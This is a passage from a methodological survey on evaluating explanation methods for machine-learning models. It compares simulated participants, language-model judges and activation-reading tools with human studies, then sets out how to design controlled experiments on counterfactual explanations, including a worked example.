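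## Simulated participants in place of people

A retailer with three fraud analysts can't test dozens of explanation methods on them. Some researchers therefore start with a simulated participant. They give a program the information a person would see, score its answers, and use the scores to decide which explanations to test on people. These scores are closer to a user study than sparsity or Deletion, because they measure whether an explanation helps with a particular task. But they are still a proxy that researchers have to validate.

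### Training an agent to take the test

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method of this kind called Sim Evals. Each question in a planned user study becomes a row of data that contains what a participant would see and the correct answer. The researchers train a machine-learning model, which they call an agent, on some of the rows and test it on others. They train a separate agent for each explanation method, and another that gets no explanation. If an agent that gets an explanation does no better than the one that gets none, the explanation probably lacks information that the task requires.

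The simulated agent performed three tasks. In forward simulation, it predicted a model's output from an input and an explanation. In counterfactual reasoning, it also received the output, and judged whether that output would rise if a given feature increased. The examples came from many different models, so the agent had to learn a general way of reading the explanations instead of memorising one model. In the debugging task, the agent received a set of inputs, outputs and explanations, and judged whether the model's training data contained a planted error. The error replaced the ages of 10% of high earners with the average age, 38.

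For forward simulation, Chen and colleagues compared the agents with the people in Hase and Bansal's study. For each of the other tasks they recruited 80 crowd workers, 20 for each kind of information, who answered 15 practice questions with feedback and then 15 test questions. The table gives the agents' accuracy after 16 training examples in the first two tasks, and with 1,000 inputs per question in the debugging task. (Anchors explains an output with an if-then rule. GAM is a model that adds up a separate effect for each feature.)

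| Task | Explanation | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 94.2% | 81.9% |
| | Anchors | 89.2% | 75.8% |
| | None | 82.3% | 70.7% |
| Counterfactual reasoning | LIME | 94.5% | 69.4% |
| | GAM | 53.5% | 45.7% |
| | SHAP | 52.5% | 41.4% |
| | None | 55.6% | 48.6% |
| Debugging | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | None (outputs only) | 67.3% | 40.7% |

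Wherever the agents showed a large gap between two explanations, people did too. The smaller gaps mean little because they can change with the amount of training data. In counterfactual reasoning, for example, the order of the bottom three explanations reversed when the agents had 1,000 training examples.

The forward simulation results match, but a difference between the tests weakens the comparison. Unlike Hase and Bansal's participants, the agent saw an explanation of each test input, so it may have scored 94% by inferring the answers from LIME's weights.

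The counterfactual reasoning task is better evidence. Chen and colleagues expected LIME to do well because it approximates how the model behaves near the input, while a positive SHAP score doesn't imply that raising the feature will raise the output. As they predicted, both the agents and the crowd workers did better with LIME than with SHAP. But the people who saw SHAP were right only 41.4% of the time (95% confidence interval about 35% to 48%). If the two answers were equally common, these people did worse than guessing, perhaps because they took a positive score to mean that the output would rise. An agent is unlikely to reveal this kind of harm, because it learns in training to ignore scores that don't predict the answer.

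The debugging task shows the opposite risk. With LIME, the agent found the planted error 76% of the time, while people scored 48%. The agent's result shows that the explanations contained some useful information. Chen and colleagues advise against treating an agent's accuracy as a forecast of human accuracy and recommend paying attention only to large differences.

### Simulating limited attention

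A simulated participant that can weigh hundreds of numbers at once is a poor stand-in for a human decision-maker such as a loan officer. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) built human limits into the simulated participant. Their method, XAIsim2real, uses a decision tree limited to two successive splits, trained on ten examples, with every number rounded to one significant figure.

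They also tested properties of explanations rather than existing methods. They constructed feature attributions to be as faithful as possible, some with no other requirement and others that also had to be sparse (few non-zero weights), robust (similar for similar inputs), or both. The simulated participants used these attributions for forward simulation, counterfactual simulation, and checking whether a model had used a forbidden feature, such as gender in a loan decision.

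Attention mattered in forward simulation. To predict an output from an attribution, a participant has to multiply each feature $x_j$ by its weight $w_j$ and add up the results. One version of the simulated participant received the full sum. The other received only the part contributed by $T$, the two features with the largest weights:

$$\text{Full attention: }\sum_{j=1}^{d}w_jx_j\qquad\qquad\text{Limited attention: }\sum_{j\in T}w_jx_j$$

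With full attention, the simulated participants did equally well with faithful and sparse explanations. With limited attention, they did best with sparse ones, which contain less information to ignore. Attention made no difference in the other two tasks, where faithful explanations were best for spotting a forbidden feature and robust ones were best for counterfactual simulation.

Nofshin and colleagues then tested these predictions on 156 people who passed comprehension checks, about ten for each kind of explanation in each condition. The participants diagnosed imaginary aliens, and one condition limited their attention with a timer. The simulation predicted 17 differences between pairs of explanations. Seven were significant in people, and none was significant in the opposite direction. None of the five differences predicted under time pressure was significant.

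With ten people per group, the study could detect only large differences, so the ten effects it did not find may still exist. The researchers also compared the better-performing half of each group and found that 13 of the 17 differences were significant, including an advantage for sparse over faithful explanations under time pressure. But this analysis leaves about five people per group and selects them by the same outcome it compares. Dropping the low scorers reduces the variation within each group, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. The evidence that limited attention makes people prefer sparse explanations is therefore weak, although the idea is plausible.

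The study's design also made agreement between simulated and real participants more likely. The researchers picked models for which the four kinds of explanation would conflict, and included test questions that the simulated participants had answered correctly with the best explanation and wrongly with the others. This is a sensible way to look for an effect in a small study, but it doesn't show how often simulations would correctly predict people's results with ordinary models and questions.

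A simulation can correctly predict how well people perform but be wrong about why. People did well at counterfactual simulation with robust explanations, as predicted, but their written strategies showed that many had ignored the explanations and worked out rules from the practice examples. The decision tree did not represent this behavior. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that unchanging explanations are easier to ignore, which leaves people free to study the examples.

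### Language models and the two-phase protocol

A language model needs no training to take such a test, and it can read explanations written in ordinary prose. Researchers commonly use it in a protocol with two phases, which *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* sets out formally. In the first phase, a predictor $P$ sees an input $x$, the model's output $h(x)$ and a changed input $x'$, and predicts the model's output for $x'$. In the second, it also sees $e$, an explanation of the original output:

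$$\hat y_1=P\big(x,h(x),x'\big)\qquad\hat y_2=P\big(x,h(x),x',e\big)\qquad\Delta=\text{Accuracy}(\hat y_2)-\text{Accuracy}(\hat y_1)$$

The difference $\Delta$ is the explanation's score. This method is counterfactual simulation with a no-explanation baseline, and the predictor can be a person or a program.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested both people and simulated participants, using yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA that take several facts to answer. In one example, a language model answers "no" when asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. A changed version of the question asks whether they could if someone altered them to the size, shape and weight of real pins. The model's explanation mentions the different shapes and weights, which suggests that its answer will change. But the explanation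 also includes the point that Oscars are awards and not meant as targets, which suggests that the answer will stay the same.

The researchers changed each question in seven ways. Three language models wrote new versions freely, and four methods made controlled changes, such as swapping a word for a near-synonym or adding a relevant fact. The models that had answered the original questions also explained their answers, either as step-by-step reasoning or as a justification given after the answer. GPT-3.5 and the stronger GPT-4.1 served as judges, or simulated participants. The 28 human participants, all students, saw only explanations by GPT-4.

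Explanations appeared to help the judges far more than the people. On average, they raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and the stronger judge's by about 15, while people's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. If people's roughly 700 answers in each phase were independent, a rough 95% confidence interval for their change in accuracy is −3 to +7 points. The human result is therefore also compatible with no improvement, although Hong and Roth conclude that explanations consistently improve accuracy for both judges and people.

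Much of the gap between judges and people comes from how answers were scored. Judges could decline to answer, which counted as a mistake, but people had to guess. The next table separates the two effects for GPT-4's step-by-step explanations. Its figures are averages of the published results over the seven kinds of change, and the human figures also include the justifications that GPT-4 gave after answering.

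| Predictor | Questions answered | Correct, out of all questions | Correct, out of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker judge | 52.1% → 85.2% | 43.9% → 73.9% | 84.3% → 85.5% |
| Stronger judge | 64.1% → 81.3% | 54.0% → 69.9% | 84.0% → 85.8% |
| People | 100% → 100% | 61.4% → 63.4% | 61.4% → 63.4% |

The explanations mainly made the judges willing to answer more questions. They were of some use, since the judges got most of the extra questions right and those were presumably harder. But a judge forced to guess in the first phase would have got some of them right too. If each unanswered question earns half a mark, as a coin toss would on average, the judges' gains fall from 30 and 16 points to about 13 and 7.

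People's confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose by only two percentage points. One participant reasoned that because the explanation compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, the model would call police officers' work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a persuasive detail that doesn't determine the model's next answer.

The judges and the people also differed on which questions explanations helped with. People gained most (six points) when the changed question included an added fact. The stronger judge gained only one point on those questions from GPT-4's step-by-step explanations, because it was already right 82% of the time. Each human figure is based on 100 answers per phase, so these comparisons are rough. Overall, a judge gave the same answer as a person about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for two coin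 tosses. That figure would be easier to interpret if the study reported how often two people agreed.

### Information about the model or about the question

A second study by the same researchers, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared attributions with models' own explanations, using only language models as predictors. Three models answered questions about short passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. The study covered 1,204 pairs of questions. To make the attributions comparable with prose, the researchers put them into sentences. For example, they wrote "The model mainly relies on the following sentences" and then gave the passage's most influential sentence.

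| Explanation | Gain in exactly correct predictions (points, across three models) |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most influential sentence and words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Justification given after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten fluently by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Fluent rewriting removed most of the benefit of quoting the influential sentence, so the ranking doesn't just reflect a preference for smooth prose. Step-by-step reasoning scored highest, but most of its benefit seems to come from the information it contains about the passage. Reading Llama's reasoning improved the judge's predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points, and its predictions of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average. About three quarters of the gain therefore required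 no information about the model whose answers the judge was predicting.

In one case, the judge first predicted that a model would give a founding date for an "Office of Eastern Medicine". After seeing the reasoning, which included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, the judge correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer. The judge could have checked this fact in the passage itself, and could infer the model's answer from it. A person might benefit in the same way, but the score would be misleading as a measure of how well the explanation describes the model.

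The study also tested the explanations by training small models on them, a method closer to Sim Evals. The two methods agreed most on step-by-step reasoning. For the attributions, their results were weakly or even negatively correlated, so an explanation's score can depend on the kind of simulator used.

### Simulators that bypass the explanation

Language models can often do the classifier's task themselves, so they can score well without using an explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* by repeating and extending an earlier protocol, ConSim. In ConSim, a language model learns about a text classifier from 20 examples, with or without explanations, then predicts the classifier's outputs for 20 new texts. The researchers select the texts so that the classifier misclassifies half of them, so a language model that always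 gave the true label would score 50%.

In one condition, the simulator received only a description of the task and the names of the classes, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's outputs. It still scored above 70% on several datasets, which requires reproducing at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. It could do this without any information about the classifier, presumably because the same texts cause the same errors in both.

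Adding explanations changed few predictions. The gains were statistically significant for the main simulator but small compared with the variation between settings. Two of the other three simulators showed a similar pattern, and the third, Llama-3.1-8B, showed the opposite. Instructing the simulator to imitate a classifier generally lowered its scores.

Explanations of very different quality could also score the same. One classifier sorted biographies into dentists, physicians and surgeons. For "dentist", one explanation method listed terms such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth" as evidence in favour, while another listed "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor" as evidence against. Both methods had an average score of 71.2%.

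ConSim's designers had anticipated this problem and offered a version that replaces the class names with labels such as "Class_1", so the simulator has to learn what each label means. Poché and colleagues found that this version also allows a shortcut. They added a sham explanation that only names the class, for instance by matching Class_0 with "surgeon". It contains no information about how the classifier decides, but it outscored every genuine method they compared. This is another form of leakage, because the explanation reveals what the labels mean. Removing the class names from explanations wouldn't fully solve the problem, since "performs operations" identifies a surgeon almost as well.

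These results cast more doubt on some earlier scores than on others. A simulator's raw accuracy is weak evidence about an explanation, because much of it may come from knowing the task. The two-phase protocol subtracts the effect of that knowledge, so this objection does not apply to the gains in either study by Hong and Roth. But a gain can still be too low if the simulator ignores a useful explanation, or too high if the explanation supplies the answer or helps with the task itself. Rankings from the version with hidden class names are the most doubtful, at least until researchers compare them with a sham explanation.

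Poché and colleagues say they have not shown that simulators ignore explanations. Their simulators were fairly small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and did no step-by-step reasoning. The tasks were also familiar. Gains were clearest where the labels were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, so the researchers recommend using difficult or novel tasks, including more of the classifier's mistakes in the test, and using several simulators. They also mention ALMANACS (2023), which scores several types of explanation by how well they help predict a language model's behaviour. The same checks would be worth making on that benchmark.

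### Tools that read a model's activations

A much more capable simulator can also fail to benefit from an explanation. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a system that looks for odd behaviour by language models in real conversations and runs experiments to find the cause. In one conversation, the model Gemma misstated the range of the function randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in one of 30.

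The researchers turned such experiments into a prediction test. An AI agent read the conversation and a claim that a certain edit to the prompt would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points, then gave the probability that the claim was true. The researchers used only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points or by no more than 15, so that each claim was clearly true or false.

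Some agents could also use one of three tools that read activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. An activation oracle answers questions about activations, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in prose, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them into labelled features. In earlier tests, all three had helped uncover behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model.

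None of the tools helped the agents. Karvonen and colleagues measured success by how often an agent gave a higher probability to a random true claim than to a random false one. For 1,294 claims about Gemma, the tools changed this figure by between −1.2 and +0.4 percentage points, depending on the tool and its settings, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. The result was similar for a second model and with agents from three AI companies.

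The tools' output changed some predictions, but it misled the agent often enough to offset the cases where it helped. The output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit changed and the behaviour in question, but hardly ever connected them. Among claims whose edit changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output included the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. An agent that already had the conversation could guess that both were relevant, so it needed the output to connect them.

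The test measures how much explanations help AI agents, not how much they help people. Someone who finds a long conversation hard to analyse might get more from a prose description of the activations than an AI agent does, or it might mislead them more often. In the same paper, explanations from models trained to explain their own behaviour helped weak simulators but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. An explanation's value therefore depends on what its reader could already work out, and nobody has established which simulator, if any, resembles a human reader in that respect.

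### What a simulator's score can justify

Simulators are best suited to ruling out explanations. If several capable simulators, given plenty of practice, do no better with an explanation than without it, the explanation probably lacks the information the task requires, and a user study of it is a poor use of money. Before rejecting it, researchers should check that the simulators improve when someone adds the missing information, since Poché and colleagues showed that a simulator's score may barely move for other reasons. Simulators can also miss information that people would use. In XAIsim2real, people beat the decision tree at spotting forbidden features because they treated any non-zero weight as a sign that the model had used the feature, while the tree had learned a higher cut-off.

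A good score with simulated participants shows that a program could extract an answer from the explanation, but people may overlook that information, misread it, or become more confident without becoming more accurate. The score can therefore justify including the explanation in a user study, but not skipping the study.

To use simulators more ambitiously, researchers would need evidence that a simulator's gains from explanations predict people's gains, across many explanations and several tasks that the simulator was not tuned on. The simulator and the people would need the same baseline condition and the same questions and rules, including whether they may decline to answer. The researchers should publish the simulator's predictions before testing anyone. They should also test people on some of the explanations that the simulator screened out, to find out whether any of those are useful.

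That evidence is most lacking for counterfactual explanations, such as telling a person that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. The simulations described here tested attributions, rules, concepts, models' explanations of their own answers and tools that read activations. None tested whether a simulated participant can predict how much a person will learn from a counterfactual explanation.

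## How to design a controlled study of counterfactual explanations

Testing whether counterfactual explanations help people still requires human participants. The researcher first has to decide whom the participants represent and what those people would do with an explanation.

### The user, the use and the outcome

A refused loan applicant uses a counterfactual to decide what to change, while an auditor might read hundreds of them to find out how the model treats income. Kuhl and colleagues criticise evaluations that leave out the purpose and the intended user, because they can lead researchers to conclude that one kind of explanation is better everywhere. Their own game, the Alien Zoo, has the narrower aim of testing whether counterfactuals help novices learn about unfamiliar data.

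The study should test participants on a task they can't already do well without the explanation. Sixt and colleagues rejected several tasks before they asked people which attributes a network relied on. Matching images to a concept shows that people can read an explanation, but not that they have learned anything about the model. Predicting a network's outputs requires so much understanding that lay people often score poorly. Asking whether a model was fit for use failed in pilot studies because people approved models they knew were biased.

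People asked whether a model is right tend to find reasons to agree with whatever prediction they see. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues measured this confirmation bias with an agreement task and designed another task to limit it. In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction about a photograph with an explanation, and rated their confidence in the prediction. With Grad-CAM heatmaps on photographs of birds, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the incorrect ones.

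In the distinction task, participants saw four predictions for the same photograph side by side, each with its own explanation, and tried to pick the correct one. They had to compare the explanations, so they could not simply agree with the model. With Grad-CAM, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the model had identified the bird correctly and 26.4% of the time when it had not, compared with 25% for guessing.

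The researchers hid the species names so that participants could not rely on what they knew about birds. Without names or explanations, participants could not have told the four options apart, so the study compared their accuracy with chance instead of with the accuracy of a group that saw no explanations. It can therefore show that explanations contain usable information, but not that people decide better with them than with the names alone. A version for counterfactuals could show four possible labels, each with the change to the photograph that would make the model stop predicting that label.

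### Keeping prior knowledge out of the results

Participants who know the subject may answer correctly without using the explanation. An invented task, such as feeding aliens, prevents this, but the results may not carry over to subjects like loans, where people's beliefs affect how they read an explanation. As a compromise, *Beyond Satisfaction* used the choice of when to start claiming an American Social Security pension. The decision is real, but most participants knew little about how to make it well.

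If the task has to be familiar, researchers can balance the cases so that knowing the right answer doesn't help participants predict the model's output. Making the model wrong in half the cases isn't enough. If eight of 16 film reviews are positive and the model calls all 16 positive, it is wrong about half of them, but a participant who always answers "positive" predicts every output. Hase and Bansal avoided this by using equal numbers of four kinds of case: positive reviews that the model rated positive, positive reviews that it rated negative, and the same two kinds for negative reviews. The true label then gave participants no information about the model's output. In their counterfactual simulation test, each changed input also had a 50% chance of keeping the original output, so participants gained nothing by assuming that every change would alter the output.

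Colin and colleagues also removed the true labels from the examples that participants studied, because participants don't need them to predict the model's output. A drawback of balancing is that participants see a model that is wrong far more often than one they would normally use, so the study provides little evidence about how much they would rely on a good model.

### Generated or hand-written counterfactuals

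Researchers who write the explanations themselves control what participants read. Kuhl and colleagues call this a "Wizard of Oz" design. They object that real methods sometimes produce unhelpful explanations, and that a test should include these. For instance, the network used by Sixt and colleagues slightly altered the background of its counterfactual images, which misled some participants. Hand-written counterfactuals can show whether an ideal explanation would help, but a study that aims to validate a benchmark needs generated ones, because benchmarks rank the methods that generate them.

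Researchers can still choose among generated counterfactuals if they fix their selection rules in advance and report how many they discarded. They should also check the model. Kuhl and colleagues limited the depth of their decision tree because an overly complex tree picks up accidental patterns, and players might then have been shown counterfactuals with changes to irrelevant plants. They also confirmed that the best possible diet produced no counterfactual.

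### Choosing the comparison conditions

Each comparison answers a different question, and a study often needs more than one.

| What the comparison group sees | What the comparison shows | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| The same cases and outputs, without explanations | Whether adding the explanation helps | Crediting the explanation with what people learn from examples |
| Cases sorted by the model's certainty | Whether the explanation beats a cheap alternative | Recommending a complex method where a table would do |
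| A rival explanation | Which explanation helps more | Treating a benefit of any explanation as a benefit of counterfactuals |
| A non-informative explanation | Whether the content matters | Mistaking extra attention for understanding |

The sorted display needs as much care as the explanation. Sixt and colleagues tried several versions of their grid before choosing columns that each cover a fifth of the model's score range. For a loan model, the equivalent is a table of past applications sorted by the model's predicted probability of approval.

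Researchers comparing rival explanations must decide whether to simplify them. One model in HIVE predicts with a decision tree of 511 nodes, and pilot participants found its explanations overwhelming, so the researchers asked people to make only the last two decisions. Colin and colleagues object to adapting methods this way because complexity affects how useful an explanation is. If a simplified explanation does well, the result supports using the simplified version, not the original.

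A non-informative explanation controls for the possibility that any explanation makes people pay more attention. Colin and colleagues used heatmaps computed from the image alone, without the model, as this control. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, 189 people practised on ten pension problems and then solved ten more without help. During practice, a third of them received useful explanations, a third received "placebic" explanations with no new information, and a third received none. In the test, people given useful explanations made significantly smaller errors than people given placebic ones (p = 0.0025), but not significantly smaller errors than people given none (p = 0.073). People given useful explanations also earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy than either other group. Without the group that received no explanation, the study could not have separated the benefit of the useful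 explanations from any harm from the placebic ones.

Placebos are particularly important in studies of confidence or satisfaction. Participants in *Beyond Satisfaction* found placebo and useful explanations equally satisfying. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used language models as judges and found that written explanations raised confidence without improving accuracy. It traced the increase to the presence of text rather than its content.

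A placebo for a counterfactual can be a sentence of similar length that repeats what participants already know, such as "The model compared your income, debts and job history with its criteria and refused your application." This is safer than a counterfactual with randomly chosen changes, which is probably false, or one taken from another applicant, which may be false for the participant's application. A false counterfactual could mislead participants and make the real ones look better than they are.

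### Equalising the information

Each counterfactual is also an extra example, so the comparison group should see enough additional examples to make the totals equal. If one group studies 16 applications with a counterfactual for each, it sees the model's output for 32 inputs. The comparison group should then see 32 applications with their outputs, because with only 16 it may do worse simply from having fewer examples. Sixt and colleagues likewise showed every group the same number of images.

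Reading time is harder to equalise. Hase and Bansal gave each group the same number of examples and let people read at their own pace, but note that researchers could fix the reading time instead. People who see longer explanations would then have less time for each example, but without a limit they may learn more because they study for longer. Letting people set their own pace is closer to ordinary use, and researchers can record the time to check whether it could account for a difference between groups.

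### Leakage, and whether to show explanations during the test

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) tests for leakage by checking whether a reader can predict the model's output from the explanation alone. Counterfactuals for a model with two possible outputs always fail this test. If the outputs are 0 and 1, and the counterfactual $x'$ really does change the decision, then

$$h(x)=1-h(x')$$

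If everyone used this shortcut, people shown counterfactuals would score 100%. The study would then show a gain of 40 percentage points over a comparison group that scored 60%, even if nobody had learned anything.

Telling people only what to change, without the new outcome, would still hint at the model's current prediction, because advice to raise one's income suggests a refusal. A counterfactual reveals less when there are more possible outputs. If it leads to one of seven obesity levels, it rules out only that level as the current prediction, which raises the chance of a correct guess from one in seven to one in six.

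*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* corrects for leakage by measuring the gain from explanations separately for those that leak and those that don't, then averaging the two gains. Every two-output counterfactual leaks, so there is no second gain to average, and researchers have to change the test instead. The simplest solution, used by Hase and Bansal, is to keep the explained cases separate from the test cases. This measures whether people learned something general, but it also tests their memory, and some of Hase and Bansal's participants found it hard to retain what they had learned. Colin and colleagues reduced this burden by giving people reference examples to consult during the test.

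Withholding explanations during the test is unrealistic if users would normally have them. A loan officer reviewing a refusal, for example, could read the counterfactual while deciding. Researchers can then show the explanation but ask a question it doesn't answer, such as whether the refusal was a mistake. Baer and colleagues could show heatmaps during a prediction test because the decisive feature appeared at a random place on each curve, so its position didn't reveal the class. If a model has only two outputs, a counterfactual can't be shown safely in a prediction test, because it describes what would produce one output and so reveals that the model predicted the other.

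Comparison conditions can also reveal information they are meant to withhold. Lukassen and colleagues left out several planned combinations of information because their written explanations described data that was supposed to be hidden.

### Separate groups or the same people twice

Testing the same people with and without explanations requires fewer participants, because each person serves as their own comparison. But the first test can affect the second. Hase and Bansal always tested people without explanations first, and Colin and colleagues criticise this design because practice could heavily bias the results.

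Reversing the order for half the participants solves only part of the problem. Let $\tau$ be the true benefit of the explanations and $p$ the improvement from practice. People who start without explanations appear to gain $\tau+p$. People who start with them carry over some of what they learned, $c$, into the test without explanations, so their apparent gain is $\tau-p-c$. The average over the two orders is

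$$\frac{(\tau+p)+(\tau-p-c)}{2}=\tau-\frac{c}{2}$$

Having half the participants see explanations first and half see them second cancels out the effect of practice, but not what people retain from the explanations. If explanations improve accuracy by ten points and people keep eight of those points once the explanations are removed, the measured gain will average six points, because those who see explanations first will show a gain of only two. The underestimate is largest when explanations teach people something lasting, so separate groups are usually better for studying learning. They also let researchers test a new method later without repeating the whole study, as Colin and colleagues point out.

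The order of cases within a group also matters. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Nourani and others in which people who saw an AI's correct decisions first came to rely on it too much, while people who saw its mistakes first underestimated it. The paper's own two experiments, with 713 people, found smaller effects. Participants corrected boxes that a supposed AI had drawn around faces in blurred photographs. In the first experiment, the AI was right on 60% of the images overall, but its accuracy rose from 40% to 80% for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed constant for a third. The order had a small effect on how much people agreed with the AI, but no such effect when the change came between two sessions instead of within one. Shuffling the cases separately for each participant is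 easy and prevents even a small order effect from favouring one condition.

Some questions, such as which explanation people prefer, require every participant to see every explanation. In *From Facts to Foils*, the smart-home study, all 17 participants were personal contacts of the researchers. They rated the causal explanations much clearer in wording than the counterfactuals (4.24 out of 5, against 2.94), but about equally useful in content (3.53, against 3.65). Based on these ratings, a designer could keep the content of the counterfactuals and rewrite the wording.

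The study can support little more than such suggestions. Its 102 rankings come from only 17 people, who each ranked explanations for six scenes and may have guessed which explanation the researchers had developed. Participants favoured causal explanations most in the first two scenes, which involved time pressure or simple events, so the effect of the situation is hard to separate from the effect of scene order. The explanations sometimes differed in content as well as form. In one scene, the causal explanation for dim lighting was that only one person was in the room, while the counterfactual was that the lights would be brighter if someone connected a device to the projector. A larger study could test whether people resolve problems faster with counterfactuals when they have time to read them, instead of asking which explanations they prefer.

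### Preparing and checking participants

People who misunderstand the task can make a good explanation look useless. Sixt and colleagues showed participants three tutorial videos, each under four minutes and followed by a written summary and a comprehension test. Anyone who failed a test could study the material again, but could not continue after a second failure. The videos used idealised explanations of biases that did not appear in the study, so they taught people to read the explanations without revealing the answers.

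Comprehension tests can also make the groups unequal. If a difficult explanation comes with a difficult test, only the most able people in that group will remain. Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by giving everyone the comprehension test before assigning groups. A test of a specific kind of explanation has to come after assignment, so researchers should report how many people failed it in each group.

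Attention checks should disturb the task as little as possible. In the Alien Zoo, players twice had to enter the current size of their pack. The researchers also looked for people who chose diets in under two seconds or kept repeating a diet that wasn't working. Buttons that appeared only after a delay discouraged players from skipping the instructions and feedback.

Pay should reward correct answers, because participants on a flat fee earn most per hour by rushing. Sixt and colleagues paid an average of £11.45 an hour, including 40p for each correct answer. They put the cost of comparing one explanation with their baseline at about £1,400. Simpler studies can be much cheaper. For example, the 50 participants in one of the HIVE studies received a total of $70.

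Pilot studies reveal confusing instructions and tasks that are too easy or too hard. If the comparison group already scores close to 100%, a useful explanation can't raise scores much (a ceiling effect). If the task is so hard that everyone guesses, even a useful explanation may not help (a floor effect). Sixt and colleagues ran more than ten pilots, then a preliminary study of 50 people to check that their sorted grid left room for improvement. It did, because only 49% of the 43 people whose answers they kept noticed that colour mattered. Kuhl and colleagues ran their second Alien Zoo experiment because the control group in the first showed a floor effect. Pesenti and colleagues used pilots to pick easy and difficult images.

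Pre-registration means publishing the hypotheses, the main outcome and the analysis plan before collecting data. Researchers who test three comparisons on each of five outcomes have 15 chances to find a significant result, and pre-registration prevents them from presenting a lucky one as their prediction.

### A worked design: does sparsity predict performance?

*FCx* (2026), a method for generating counterfactuals, is designed to change as few features as possible so that users can interpret the explanations more easily. But changing more features could plausibly help users too, since a counterfactual with three changes gives them information about more features than one with a single change. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which people seemed to prefer counterfactuals with three or four changes. A controlled experiment could test whether people learn more from counterfactuals with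 one change or with several.

The intended users are novices who want to learn how an unfamiliar system makes decisions. Participants learn to predict whether a machine will accept or reject mineral samples from six readings with invented names, each ranging from 0 to 20. The researchers train a model on synthetic samples, then change one reading at a time to find out which readings it uses. Suppose the model accepts a sample when A + B is greater than C + D, and ignores the other two readings.

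| | A | B | C | D | A + B − C − D | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 8 | 7 | 11 | 9 | −5 | Reject |
| Sparse counterfactual | 14 | 7 | 11 | 9 | +1 | Accept |
| Dense counterfactual | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 | +1 | Accept |

Both counterfactuals have a total change of 6, so they score the same on proximity. They also cross the model's boundary by the same amount. Each change in the dense counterfactual is necessary, because undoing any one of them returns the model's total to −1 and its output to "reject". If dense counterfactuals do worse, irrelevant changes therefore can't be the reason.

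The sparse and dense counterfactuals still differ in Euclidean distance (6 for the sparse one and about 3.5 for the dense one). If people learn more from the sparse counterfactuals, closeness cannot be the reason, because they are no closer than the dense ones on either measure. If people learn more from the dense ones, closeness could be the reason, and the researchers would need a second experiment that equalises Euclidean distance.

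Three generators supply the counterfactuals: one minimises a formula, one tries random changes, and one repeatedly alters candidates and keeps the best. Each produces many candidates for many samples. For each generator, the researchers keep 16 samples for which it found both a sparse and a dense counterfactual. Both counterfactuals must meet the conditions above and be about equally close to the training data. The model accepts half of the samples. Within each set of counterfactuals, the four relevant readings change equally often. A result that appears with all three generators is unlikely to be a quirk of one generator or one set of samples.

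After passing a comprehension check, participants join one of four groups at random, and a third of each group works with each generator's samples. For each of the 16 samples, they predict the output and then see the following:

| Group | Information after each prediction |
|---|---|
| Sparse | The output and a counterfactual with one change |
| Dense | The output and a counterfactual with three changes |
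| Baseline | The output and another sample with the opposite output |
| Placebo | The same as the baseline group, plus a sentence that repeats the readings and the output |

Every participant sees 32 inputs with their outputs. During the test, they can consult a table of all 32, sorted by the model's certainty. For the sparse and dense groups, the table also highlights the readings that each counterfactual changed. The baseline is therefore demanding, and the test doesn't depend on memory.

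The test has 24 new samples, 12 of which the model accepts. Participants predict the outputs without explanations or feedback, so no counterfactual can reveal an answer. The researchers choose the samples so that no single reading predicts more than 15 of the 24 outputs, because otherwise people could do well with a rule such as "accept if A is high". The main outcome is the number of correct predictions. Participants then say which readings the machine uses and in which direction, and finally rate the explanations.

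The researchers first run a pilot with only the baseline group. If the group's average accuracy is below about 55%, they make the task easier by choosing test samples further from the model's decision boundary, and if it is above about 80%, they make the task harder by choosing samples closer to it.

The researchers calculate sparsity, both kinds of proximity, validity and closeness to the training data for the 96 counterfactuals that participants see. A generator's published average would be unsuitable because it includes counterfactuals that the selection rules excluded. The researchers should use the values as displayed on the screen, since rounding a reading from 14.4 to 14 could make a valid counterfactual invalid. They can then check whether the two groups of counterfactuals differ only in sparsity and Euclidean distance, as intended.

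The researchers should register in advance how they will interpret each outcome, including how large a difference would matter in practice.

| Result | What it would mean for sparsity as a benchmark |
|---|---|
| Sparse group does better than dense and baseline groups | Reducing three changes to one helps people learn this task |
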